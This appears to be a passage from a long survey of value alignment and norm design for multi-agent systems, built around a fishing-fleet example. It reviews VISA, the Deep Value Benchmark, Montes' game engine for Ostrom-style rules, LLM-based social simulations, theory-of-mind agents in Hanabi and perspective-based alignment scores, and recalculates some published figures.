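Chen and colleagues trained the rewriter with reinforcement learning. Each attempt earned one reward for matching the target scores and another for agreeing with the facts in the original. The table compares VISA with the same small model before training and with larger models given instructions in a prompt. A value match of 1 means the rewritten answer has the same relative emphasis as the target.

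| | Agreement with the original | Value match |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| VISA | 0.87 | 0.71 |

VISA's advantage is in preserving content. On values, it gains only 0.04 over the untrained model, and some of the prompted models match the target better. The comparison omits an obvious baseline, the original answer left unchanged. That answer would preserve the content perfectly, and it might match the target values fairly well, because the most common target for any single value in the training data is no change.

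Chen and colleagues trained the detector to imitate GPT-4o, so the value scores also depend on how that model applies Schwartz's theory. They did check the results with people, who preferred VISA's rewrites to its competitors' in 57% of comparisons.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues found that training a model on mathematics problems unintentionally shifted its answers to questions about values. They then used VISA to search for a way of phrasing the training material that would limit the shift. In the larger of two models, this reduced the shift by 43%, and the score on a mathematics test stayed at about 58%. Operators who retrain a fleet's agents to navigate better may therefore want to recheck the agents' values.

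VISA works on the text a model writes, so a fishing agent could explain a decision in terms of benevolence and still trawl past the drifting boat without helping.

### Values and surface features

A language model can also infer a user's values from her past choices, but those choices usually fit more than one explanation. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, and they all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant might conclude that she values making her own decisions, or that she likes family doctors. The Shanghai driver posed the same problem, because her routes could be explained by a wish to save fuel as well as time.

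In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models infer a person's values from her choices or follow surface features instead. They paired the five Schwartz values with a social focus, and six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and repairing past wrongs, with features that people had judged to be matters of taste, such as formal or informal language. In one example, a user always prefers an AI tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and treats all users alike. The model then has to predict whether she will choose a new tool that avoids harm but doesn't adapt, or one that corrects errors and does adapt. If it predicts that she will choose the tool that avoids harm, it has followed the value and not the surface feature.

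Nine models answered about 105,000 such questions and followed the value 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Seeing 40 of the user's past choices instead of five made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Models followed tradition (51%) and universalism (42%) more often than other values. Telling the models to look for the deeper value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

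It isn't clear that the models made a mistake. The user's past choices fit both explanations perfectly, and Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that follows the value. In one of their checks, people who already knew which value the user preferred identified the right option 91% of the time. Models also did well with that information, so the difficulty lies in inferring the value from choices. The newest models tested date from April 2025, and the results may not hold for current ones. But the design shows that to find out what a fleet's agents had learned, its operators would have to test them on cases where an owner's values and habits favor different choices.

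### Writing values down

Companies that deploy language models write documents that combine values with rules, rather than leaving the models to infer values from examples. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, combines general objectives, fixed rules, and defaults that developers and users can change. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should act and why.

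A model still has to learn to act on such a document. Examples may not be enough to teach it, because an example can fit both the written value and a surface feature. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested usually followed the surface feature. If every example of a justified rescue took place at night, a fishing agent might learn that the closure does not apply at night.

### Are preferences values?

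Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to treating preferences as values. A choice may express a value, or it may result from impulse, addiction or social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of what others will think. A ranking of preferences also leaves out the reasons for them. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, even though each side has arguments that the other could answer.

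Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have a partial defence, since they ask people both which option they prefer and which better serves a particular value. Someone can prefer the cheaper train and admit that the other is more comfortable. But the weights on the values come from overall choices, so an owner who breaks his resolutions every weekend will appear to value them less than he does.

Edelman and colleagues also criticise specifying values in plain text, including Anthropic's method of training on written principles and OpenAI's Model Spec. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful does not settle whether the model should give them, refuse, or explain the concepts. If a company adds "but be safe" after something goes wrong, nobody can predict how the new phrase will interact with the old one. This criticism is weaker when a document gives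 reasons and an order of priority, but the company still has to test the model to find out how it will resolve a conflict.

As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another. In one such project, interviewers ask people what they pay attention to when making a meaningful choice. A person who starts with a political slogan may end up talking about kindness or support. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

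Learned values are also hard to inspect. The weights in the train study are easy to read, but the meaning of comfort is spread across the connections of a neural network. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting it as a limitation of their method. Montes and Sierra's formula for equality may be crude, but an owner who disagrees with it can see what to change.

Defenders of learning can reply that a system doesn't need to rely on learned values alone. The fleet can keep an explicit quota, with a stated condition and a fine, and let each agent use learned values for everything the quota doesn't cover. The owners can read and amend the quota even if they can't read the network. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' approach allows this, because their model of the environment can include penalties for violating a norm, although the agent then treats the norm only as a risk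 of a penalty.

The owners could also use learned meanings to choose the norms. Montes and Sierra's search needs a function that scores each final state for equality, and this could be a network trained on the owners' own comparisons. If some owners think equality means equal time at the good spot and others think it means equal catches, the network can't match all their comparisons, and its coherence would fall. The owners would then know that they needed to agree on a meaning before comparing any rules.

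## Can the effects of a norm be predicted before it is adopted?

Once the owners agree on what equality means, they still need to know which rule would bring it about. Trying each rule for a season is risky because a bad one might ruin the fish stock, so Montes also allows for testing norms on a model of the system. The agents in the simulated tax society never reacted to the norms, but skippers will change their plans when the rules change, and a forecast has to account for that.

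In 2022, Montes, Osman and Sierra published the Action Situation Language for this purpose. A community uses it to describe its situation and a proposed rule, and a program computes how self-interested participants would respond.

### Rules that override other rules

The language is based on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. Her Institutional Analysis and Development framework divides social life into action situations, in which participants' actions jointly produce outcomes. The physical surroundings, the community's characteristics and the rules shape each situation, but a community can usually change only the rules in the short term.

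Ostrom sorted rules into seven categories, as *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023) explains. The Action Situation Language uses four types:

| Type of rule | What it settles | Example from a fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Who may take part | Everyone with a boat may take part |
| Position | Which roles participants have | Each participant is a fisher |
| Choice | What each role may do | A fisher at the shore may go to any fishing spot |
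| Control | What the actions lead to | Two fishers who keep meeting at the same spot will fight |

Every rule has the form "if condition, then consequence, where constraints". For example, if a participant is a fisher, then he can go to a spot, where he is at the shore and the spot exists. The consequences of a control rule can have probabilities, so a designer can write that an offender has a 30% chance of paying a fine. She can also make an action impossible with a choice rule that cancels permission to perform it.

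Each rule has a priority. Default rules, which include laws of nature and existing customs, have priority 0. New norms have higher priorities, and when two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority applies. The owners can therefore add a norm to an existing description, see what changes and then remove the norm. They have to avoid giving contradictory rules the same priority, because the result would then depend on the order in which the program processes them.

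### From a description to a forecast

The program, which Montes calls a game engine, turns the description into an extensive-form game, a tree whose root is the starting situation and whose branches are the players' possible actions. The engine first uses the boundary and position rules to determine who is playing and in what role. It then looks up each player's options in the choice rules and adds a branch for every combination of actions. It uses the control rules to work out the situation that follows each combination. If chance affects the result, it adds a branch for each possible result. It repeats these steps until every path has reached an ending or a maximum length. When players move at the same time, the tree records that neither knows what the other has chosen.

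The designer then gives each ending a payoff for each player. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only his own. Montes uses a stricter version, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to be in equilibrium from every point in the tree onwards. This rules out empty threats. For example, a skipper can't secure a spot by threatening to ram any boat that comes near if ramming would leave him worse off.

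The program finds such an equilibrium by working backwards from the last decisions to the root. At each step, it works out what the players would do and replaces their decisions with the expected payoffs. The probability of an ending is then the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Montes and Sierra's alignment formula uses these probabilities of endings.

### Two fishers and two spots

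Ostrom and two co-authors analysed a small fishery by hand in 1994, and Montes uses the same fishery as a test case. Two fishers, Alice and Bob, leave the shore at the same time, each for one of two fishing spots. A fisher earns 10 for keeping the better spot or winning a fight there, and 5 for the other spot. Losing a fight subtracts 6, and moving between spots subtracts 2. The published probabilities imply that Alice, who is stronger, wins about five fights in eight, and that Bob, who is faster, wins about five races in eight.

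- *Default rules:* If both go to the same spot, each decides whether to stay or leave for the other one. If they meet again, they fight.
- *First in time, first in right:* Fishers who choose the same spot race to it. The winner keeps it and the loser has to leave. In the tree, a chance branch for the race replaces the choice between staying and leaving.
- *First to announce, first in right:* One fisher, drawn at random, announces a spot before anyone sets out. He is entitled to that spot if he goes there. If he breaks his word and meets the other fisher, they race. The tree gains an opening move, and the race disappears wherever the announcer keeps his promise.

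The table shows the published predictions.

| | Default | First in time | First to announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible endings | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| First destination | Alice chooses the better spot 71% of the time, and Bob 84% | Both choose the better spot | The announcer chooses the better spot and the other fisher avoids it |
| Chance of a fight | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of a race | 0% | 100% | 0% |

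Under the second rule set, Alice joins a race she will probably lose because her expected payoff is 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 3 = 5.6, slightly more than the 5 she could get by going straight to the other spot. Under the third, if Bob has announced the better spot, she stays away because following him there and having to leave would get her only 3.

The forecast for the default rules is wrong, however. Most of the predicted fights happen after both fishers have gone to the better spot. Their expected payoffs there, with Alice's first, are:

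| | Bob stays | Bob leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays | 4, 0 | 10, 3 |
| Alice leaves | 3, 10 | −1.1, −3.9 |

In the published solution, Bob always stays and Alice leaves 18% of the time. But Alice earns more by staying whatever Bob does, and if she stays, Bob earns more by leaving. So when they choose spots at the shore, Alice should go to the better one, because she can keep it, and Bob should go straight to the other and earn 5 instead of 3. With the stated payoffs, subgame perfect equilibrium therefore predicts no fights.

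The solver probably caused the mistake. It searches for strategies that minimise what the players could gain by switching, but it can stop before that gain reaches zero. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2023) repeat the figure of about 50% in *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, and the value scores that Montes later gave the default rules depend on that figure.

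The correction changes the case for the new rules. Under the default rules, Alice earns 10 and Bob 5. The race lowers her expected income to 5.6 and raises his to 7.4. Their total falls from 15 to 13 because the loser burns extra fuel on a wasted trip. So the race prevents no fights, but it does move income from the stronger fisher to the faster one. Announcements keep the total at 15 and give each fisher an even chance of the better spot. An owner who cares about equality might still prefer announcements to the default, but not as a way to prevent fights.

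### Several equilibria and very large trees

Fights are again a possible prediction if the fishers are evenly matched, so that each would win half of the fights. The game then has an equilibrium in which both choose at random at every step and fight about 51% of the time. It also has equilibria in which one always takes the better spot and the other avoids it, so they never fight. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium will occur. A convention might, for example if younger skippers usually give way to older ones, but the description of the game does not include conventions. If the program reports only one equilibrium, the owners may mistake one of several possible outcomes for the forecast.

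Having several equilibria is not a problem if they all lead to equally good results. Montes adds a norm to a three-round prisoner's dilemma that forbids players from defecting three times in a row. Each player then has to cooperate once, and the choice of round doesn't affect their earnings. There are many equilibria, but each player earns 12 in all of them, compared with 9 without the norm.

The size of the tree is a more basic obstacle. The three-round prisoner's dilemma has 64 endings. If five boats choose between two spots every day, there are 32 combinations of choices a day and about 10¹⁵ possible histories after ten days. Montes points out that several computers could build different parts of the tree at once, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. The method is therefore practical for a few agents who make a few decisions, and a fleet would have to simplify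 its situation considerably before using it.

The language also leaves out some features of real fisheries. Players know everything except what others are choosing at that moment, so a skipper can't conceal his catch. Nobody can join, leave or change roles after the start. The language would have to be extended to model a quota that depends on honest reports, or a fishery that boats enter halfway through the season.

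### Players who only want payoffs

In her forecasts, Montes assumes that everyone maximises a payoff and reasons correctly through the whole tree. This assumption fits awkwardly with Ostrom's work. According to *Institutional analysis*, a chapter on Ostrom's frameworks, they tend to assume people with limited rationality rather than all-knowing, calculating optimisers. In *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, Ostrom (2011) accepted that models can predict the outcomes of very simplified situations, but warned against using them where their assumptions do not closely fit.

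Under this assumption, as Montes concedes, her predictions also ignore how the agents' values might affect their decisions. An agent can use benevolence to judge a rule's outcome, but Montes predicts that outcome as if no agent acted out of benevolence. Such predictions are therefore least reliable for agents that decide by their values.

Another of her examples, a game devised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, shows how much this can matter. A player who breaks a norm gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. A monitor notices 60% of violations. If the monitor punishes the offender, the offender loses 9 points but the monitor also loses 2, so the monitor never punishes and the player always breaks the norm. Adding a second monitor, who can punish the first for neglecting his duty, doesn't change the prediction, because the second monitor would also lose 2 points by punishing.

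Suppose the second monitor cares about fairness and punishes every case of neglect he notices, which is again 60% of them. The first monitor's expected payoff is then 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−10) = −6.4 if he ignores a violation and −3 if he punishes it, so he punishes it. The first player therefore expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−6) = −2.4 from breaking the norm and 0 from keeping it, so he complies. A designer who considered only material payoffs would have rejected this norm, even though it works.

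A designer can correct for this, because the engine builds the tree before anyone assigns payoffs. She could increase the second monitor's payoff to include his satisfaction at seeing justice done. But she would have to know how much each participant cares about each value compared with money, and in an open system she has no way to find out.

### Simulation as a forecast

A simulation follows a sample of possible histories instead of building the whole tree, so it can handle hundreds of agents over many rounds. The agents also don't have to reason perfectly. *A situated agent-based model to reveal irrigators' options behind their actions* (2022) compares two ways of sharing water in southern France, one with daily time slots and one without. The model's results include how many plots farmers abandon and how unevenly they irrigate. The model also tracks which options farmers have under each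 arrangement, which helps explain the results.

Some simulations also let the rules change. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes agents that store rules in a format Ostrom helped design and consult them before each harvest. In some experiments, such agents developed rotation schemes or quotas without anyone imposing them. Such simulations help users of the game engine decide which rules are worth testing, a choice the engine leaves to them.

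However, someone has to program how each simulated agent decides. Montes criticizes MAIA, an earlier tool based on Ostrom's framework, because it needs a new decision procedure for every setting. Her engine can apply the same notion of equilibrium to any tree. This difference matters most for a new norm, because a programmer who writes that skippers obey a quota 80% of the time has already assumed much of the result they are trying to predict. The game engine derives compliance from the payoffs, although these may be wrong.

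### Forecasts by language models

Language models might avoid both problems. They are trained on a huge number of descriptions of how people behave, so a designer can ask a model what a particular farmer or skipper would do instead of writing a decision procedure or a list of payoffs.

Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, compared this approach with older ones on a case close to the fishery. In the basin of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, farmers decide each year how many fields to irrigate. Taking more water upstream leaves less for the farmers downstream and for the fish in the lake at the river's end. The researchers simulated 100 years with the same model of water, crops and fish, but with four ways of choosing the farmers' actions:

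- fixed rules, based on last year's yield and the expected water supply
- a language model that plays each farmer
- a language model that first describes the situation as games between the farmers and then chooses their moves
- games that an expert has corrected, with a conventional program to find the equilibrium

In the third method, the model correctly identified two of Ostrom's action situations, a water game between neighbouring farmers and a fishing game among all of them, but this did not determine how people would play them. Shi and colleagues report "strikingly different" collective behaviour from the fixed rules, the language-model farmers and the games. The river and the fish followed the same equations in all three methods, so the differences came from the assumptions about how farmers decide. A government that used only one method would not have known how much its forecast depended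 on the choice of method.

The researchers also tried to make the farmers more or less altruistic. Telling the language model to be altruistic changed behaviour less effectively than changing the payoffs in the expert's games with a tax on the harm farmers do to others. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to include values in a forecast, because a designer who writes "this skipper cares about nature" in a prompt can't assume that the simulated skipper will fish accordingly.

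*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with human data from social dilemmas, in which people in a network choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. It found that a model can resemble people in how much a group cooperates without reproducing how individuals decide. The paper concludes that such simulations cannot yet replace experiments with people. It adds that predicting how individuals respond to an intervention requires a model to get their decisions right. A new norm is an intervention of this kind, so matching the current average level of cooperation is weak evidence that a model can predict the effect of a fine.

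The same caution applies to much larger simulations. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting the effects of AI on work, describes a model of New York City with 8.4 million agents. Researchers checked the agents' overall behaviour against census and labour statistics, but those statistics describe life under existing rules. In another project, a planning agent looks for a better tax policy, much as Montes and Sierra search for norms, except that the simulated workers respond to the taxes. *Position* says that the methods and their validation could improve considerably.

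Few studies test forecasts directly. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) finds that researchers had mostly checked whether simulated behaviour looked plausible or agreed with controlled experiments, and had seldom measured how well it predicted real events. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) cites a study in which language models' decisions differed from those of both people and a rational optimiser, and depended on the wording of the prompt. According to *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, scholars disagree about the value of these simulations, which seems to vary by policy area.

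If language models direct the boats, the fleet could run copies of its own agents in a simulated fishery, with and without the proposed quota, instead of simulating people. The results would reflect whatever values influence the agents' decisions, including any that their owners never wrote down. But this works only for agents whose owners will supply a copy, and the forecast could fail as soon as an owner updates an agent or a new boat joins.

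## Can an agent judge norms by another agent's values?

An owner who refuses to share a copy of his agent may still be willing to negotiate. Suppose Alice and Bob, the two fishers in the game engine's forecast, have to agree on a rule for the better spot, or the default rules stay in force. Alice can work out which rule suits her own values, but she wastes her time if she proposes one that Bob considers worse than the default, so she needs to estimate how he would judge each rule.

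Montes sees negotiation over norms as the main use for an agent that can compute a norm's alignment from any perspective. A perspective is the agent, or chain of agents, through whose estimated beliefs and values one judges the norm. The perspective "Alice" is Alice's own judgement, and "Alice, Bob" is her estimate of Bob's. "Alice, Bob, Alice" is her estimate of what Bob thinks she wants, which could help her guess how he will interpret an offer.

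### Reasoning from another agent's position

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or values. Psychologists test children for it with a story about two dolls. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the ball to a box. From about age four, children say that Sally will look for the ball in the basket, although they know it's in the box.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people understand one another's minds. People may apply general rules about how minds work, or they may imagine themselves in the other person's place and reason as they normally would. *Combining Theory of Mind and Abductive Reasoning in Agent-Oriented Programming* (Montes, Luck and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach because it is easier to program. The paper's TomAbd agent is a BDI agent that temporarily replaces its own beliefs with its estimate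 of another agent's.

The programmer gives the agent rules about what others believe, for example that Bob can see any boat within a mile of his own. To take Bob's position, Alice's agent saves a copy of its own beliefs, uses these rules to work out which facts Bob would believe, and keeps only those. It can then apply the rules again from Bob's position to estimate what he thinks a third agent believes, and so on to any depth. In a fleet of five, an agent has 84 such chains of up to three other positions to consider. TomAbd builds an estimate only when it needs one, so it doesn't have to store and update a separate set of beliefs for each chain.

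The agent also reasons backwards from actions to beliefs, a process called abduction. Suppose Bob heads for the good spot and then turns round. If Alice's agent has a rule that Bob fishes there whenever the spot is free, it can infer that he has seen another boat there. The agent looks for missing facts that would explain the action from Bob's position, and discards any that contradict what it already knows. It then restores its own beliefs and can add the explanation to them, which lets it learn from what Bob has seen.

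### The Hanabi experiment

Montes and colleagues tested TomAbd on Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The team builds five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card played correctly earns a point, so the maximum score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, which they learn about from a limited number of hints. Each hint identifies all of a player's cards of one colour or number. If the team plays three wrong cards, it scores nothing.

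A good player learns more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose the red stack has reached 3, and Alice points out Cathy's only red card. Cathy can reason that Alice would not have given a hint about that card unless it was playable, so it must be the red 4.

The researchers ran 500 games for each team size, with and without this kind of inference, and dealt the same cards in both conditions. The table shows the averages.

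| Players | Score with inference | Score without | Points per hint with inference | Points per hint without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.6 | 14.6 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 12.5 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 11.2 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Inference raised scores by 27% to 59%, and larger teams gained most. It took hundreds of milliseconds per action. Players who rely on the literal content of hints need two hints to identify a card, one for colour and one for number, so half a point per hint is a natural benchmark. Teams usually beat this benchmark when they used inference, but usually not otherwise. The researchers estimate that inference supplied 15% to 20% of what players learned about their cards but accounted for 27% to 40% of the score.

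TomAbd's designers gave it only beginners' conventions because they wanted to measure the benefit of inference rather than compete with the best Hanabi programs, which average 24.6 points. Inference may also be risky. The standard deviation of two-player scores was 5.9 with inference and 2.9 without, possibly because some teams acted on wrong conclusions, played three wrong cards and scored nothing.

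Reasoning backwards from actions is unusually easy in Hanabi because all the players follow the same strategy, know that the others do, and want the same thing. It would be harder for Alice's agent in the fishery. Bob may have turned round because he saw another boat or because he was worried about the fish stock, and his route would be the same either way. TomAbd can infer Bob's belief only if it already knows his motive, and Montes and colleagues leave the inference of desires and intentions to later work. Hanabi therefore shows that estimating teammates' beliefs can help a team, but it doesn't test whether an agent can work out their values.

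The experiment used only one level of theory of mind, in which each player takes the position of whoever is acting. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026), which uses Hanabi to test language models, lists a second level among the requirements for correct play, along with inferring cooperative intent and simulating what will happen next. It tests these abilities in separate scenarios because a total score doesn't show which one a player lacks. The number of levels a negotiator needs is also uncertain. Montes and colleagues cite work by de Weerd and others on competitive games, where one or two levels gave a clear advantage and further levels were not worth the added complexity. De Weerd and others also found that deeper reasoning helped more in unpredictable situations, including some negotiations.

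### Alignment from a perspective

In her thesis, Montes combines this change of position with the game engine and with the value scores that she and Sierra used in the tax society. The alignment of a set of norms N with a value v from perspective P is

Algn(N, v, P) = sum over all endings z of [probability of z × f(z)]

where f is the semantics function for v as seen from P. To estimate Bob's view of a new rule, Alice's agent goes through three steps:

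1. It adds the rule to the description of the fishery and runs the game engine with its own payoffs to get the probability of each ending.
2. For each ending, it saves its own beliefs, adopts its estimate of Bob's, and scores the ending with the semantics function it attributes to him.
3. It multiplies the score by the ending's probability, adds the result to the total, and restores its own beliefs before it goes on to the next ending.

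Bob's score can differ from Alice's because he defines the value differently or because he knows different facts. Both reasons apply when Alice estimates his view of equality under the first-in-time rule, where the winner of the race earns 10 and the loser earns 5, minus 2 for the extra trip. She assumes that Bob measures equality by the ratio of the lower income to the higher one, on a scale from −1 to +1, and that he doesn't know about her travel costs.

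If Bob wins, he believes the incomes are 10 and 5, so his score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. If he loses, he knows he has earned only 3, so his score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. He wins 62% of the time, so Alice's estimate is 0.62 × 0 + 0.38 × (−0.4) = −0.15. If he knew what she really earned, the estimate would fall to −0.4.

### How the fishing rules score

Montes applies the method to five values. For three of them, Alice assumes that Bob uses her definition and applies it to himself.

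| Value | Alice's reading | The reading she assigns to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1 − 2 × Gini index | 2 × (lower income ÷ higher income) − 1, or −1 if the lower income is zero or less |
| Achievement | Her income ÷ the most that any spot yields | (2 ÷ π) × arctan(his income − hers) |
| Power | +1 for winning a fight or race, −1 for losing one, otherwise 0 | The same |
| Benevolence | +1 if there is no fight or race, otherwise −1 | The same |
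| Conformity | +1 for going to the spot one announced, −1 for going elsewhere, 0 if one announced nothing | The same |

The arctan formula gives Bob a score close to +1 when he earns much more than Alice and close to −1 when he earns much less. Montes also changes the first-to-announce rule so that Alice always makes the announcement. Earlier, the fishers drew lots for it. The table shows the published results.

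| | Default: Alice | Default: Bob | First in time: Alice | First in time: Bob | First to announce: Alice | First to announce: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 | −0.51 | 0.76 | −0.15 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 1.00 | −0.87 |
| Power | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Benevolence | −0.02 | −0.02 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
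| Sum | 1.09 | −0.57 | 0.09 | −0.73 | 3.84 | 0.13 |

From Alice's perspective, announcements are best by a wide margin. Bob's case is less clear, because every rule change improves his score on some values and worsens it on others. But announcements also have the highest sum for him, so Montes concludes that Alice would propose them and expect Bob to see them as the best available option. She adds that the conclusion depends on the accuracy of Alice's estimates, and that equal weights for the five values are just an example.

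The choice of weights can change which rule Bob prefers. If achievement counts double for him, his sums become −0.48 for the default, −0.54 for the race and −0.74 for announcements, so the default scores highest. If it counts triple, they become −0.39, −0.35 and −1.61, and the race scores highest. Alice would therefore have to know how strongly Bob wants to out-earn her to say which of the three rules he prefers. Schwartz's questionnaires measure this kind of relative importance, but the method has no step for estimating it.

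Part of the gap between Alice's scores and Bob's comes from a difference in scale. Incomes of 3 and 1 score +0.5 on Alice's reading of equality and −0.33 on the reading she assigns to Bob. When neither income is negative, her score can't fall below 0, while his can reach −1. Both scores still rank pairs of positive incomes in the same order. If r is the lower income divided by the higher one, her score is 2r ÷ (1 + r) and his is 2r − 1, and both rise with r. A positive score for her and a negative one for him therefore don't necessarily mean that she is satisfied with the incomes and he isn't. The difference in scale does affect the sums, because it changes how much equality counts relative to the other values.

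Alice and Bob really disagree about achievement. Alice wants to earn a lot, but Bob, as she imagines him, wants to earn more than Alice earns. A rule that makes both of them richer can lower his score if she gains more from it.

### The scores without the fights

The published scores for the default rules depend on the mistaken forecast of frequent fights. In the corrected forecast, Alice earns 10 and Bob earns 5, as they do when Alice announces the better spot. Bob should therefore score the two rules equally, at 0.13, and Alice's scores for them should differ only on conformity, where she gains a point for keeping her word. Alice's published equality scores also don't match her formula, which gives 0.67 for incomes of 10 and 5, not 0.84.

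The table below shows the recalculated sums. It includes the earlier version of the announcement rule, in which the fishers draw lots to decide who announces.

| | Alice | Alice's estimate for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| First in time | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| First to announce, always Alice | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| First to announce, by lot | 2.9 | 1.5 |

These figures change the advice to Alice. Bob has no reason to accept a rule under which she always announces, since he does no better under it than without an agreement. Drawing lots is the only option that both of them prefer to the default. Alice would not choose it by her own scores, which are highest for announcing every time, so looking at the rules from Bob's perspective would improve her offer.

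The result also holds if Bob's achievement counts double or triple. When the fishers draw lots, he is ahead as often as he is behind, so his average achievement score is zero whatever its weight.

### What Alice has to know already

All of this depends on Alice being right about Bob. Montes writes Bob's semantics functions and beliefs by hand, as rules in Alice's program, and the example contains no independent record of what Bob values. The example shows that an agent can compute an answer from another's perspective, but not that the answer would be accurate. The Hanabi results don't show this either, because those teams did better by inferring beliefs from actions, while the alignment method uses only TomAbd's ability to replace one set of beliefs with another.

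Montes presents the method as an improvement on agents whose values are fixed before they run, because the agent can adopt a different perspective whenever it needs to. This helps a negotiator who deals with many partners, but someone still has to write the rules for each partner and rewrite them if that partner's values change.

Alice also uses her own method to predict what will happen, and takes Bob's perspective only when scoring the results. If Bob disliked races so much that he would refuse to race, her agent would still predict a race and then estimate how much he would dislike it. Montes points out that one could easily replace Alice's payoffs and method of prediction with those she attributes to Bob. But Alice would then need to know much more about him, including what he expects other people to do.

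This becomes harder as the number of partners grows. *TOMA* (Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent cannot keep track of every belief of everyone it works with, and proposes that it summarise many beliefs in a few abstract concepts such as trust, which can depend on people's roles, norms and values. In the paper's example, a software doctor and a human doctor disagree about a diagnosis, and the software has to decide whether to insist on its own or defer to hers. It can also consider how far she trusts it, and try to earn more trust if she doesn't delegate tasks to it. An agent in the fishery could likewise estimate Bob's values from what it knows about part-time fishers in general, then adjust the estimate as it gets to know him. This would save work, but the agent would sometimes attribute values to Bob that he doesn't hold.

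### Does knowing others' values help?

Erdogan and colleagues review experiments with competitive, cooperative and mixed games in which agents with theory of mind did better than those without it. Those experiments mostly concern what others know or intend to do. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) give agents information about each other's values and let them use it to justify their behaviour.

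In one example, a woman doesn't wear a mask at the office because masks aggravate her eczema and there is no risk of infection. If her colleague cares about health, she can mention the lack of risk and keep her skin condition to herself. Agents built on the researchers' framework, Exanna, choose their reasons the same way, leaving out private facts that have no bearing on their own values or the observer's.

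The simulation has 200 agents who meet at homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic. Half care only about health and half only about freedom. An agent decides whether to wear a mask and gives its reasons to an observer, which accepts them if it would have made the same choice based on that information. The table compares Exanna with societies whose agents share either everything they know or the whole rule behind a decision. The figures are averages over ten runs.

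| | Share everything | Share whole rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience (−3 to +3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information kept back | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Departure from own goals (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The clearest benefit is privacy. Exanna agents withhold a quarter of their private information and still persuade others slightly more often, with a statistically reliable gain in acceptance of two percentage points. Social experience, which combines an agent's own payoff with others' reactions to it, improves more, perhaps partly because the agents yield more to others. Tzeng and colleagues observed that Exanna agents met more disapproval at first and then learned to depart from their own goals.

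It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from considering other agents' values, because Exanna agents consider their own as well. The study didn't include a society whose agents selected reasons by their own values alone, which would have separated the two effects. The agents also recognise each other's type on sight, so they know exactly what the observer values, a simplification that Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment suggests that accurate knowledge of others' values is moderately useful, but doesn't show how an agent could get it.

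### Inferring values from other values

Alice cannot learn everything she needs to know by watching Bob, because a negotiation is often about rules that nobody has tried. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. People care about many outcomes they have never had a chance to react to. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone could guess that he would not want one there.

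They can guess this because people value many things as a means to something else. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. Someone who knows that she fears the flu and trusts the vaccine can infer that she will want the injection, and someone who sees her get it can infer that she wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for such inferences:

value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes

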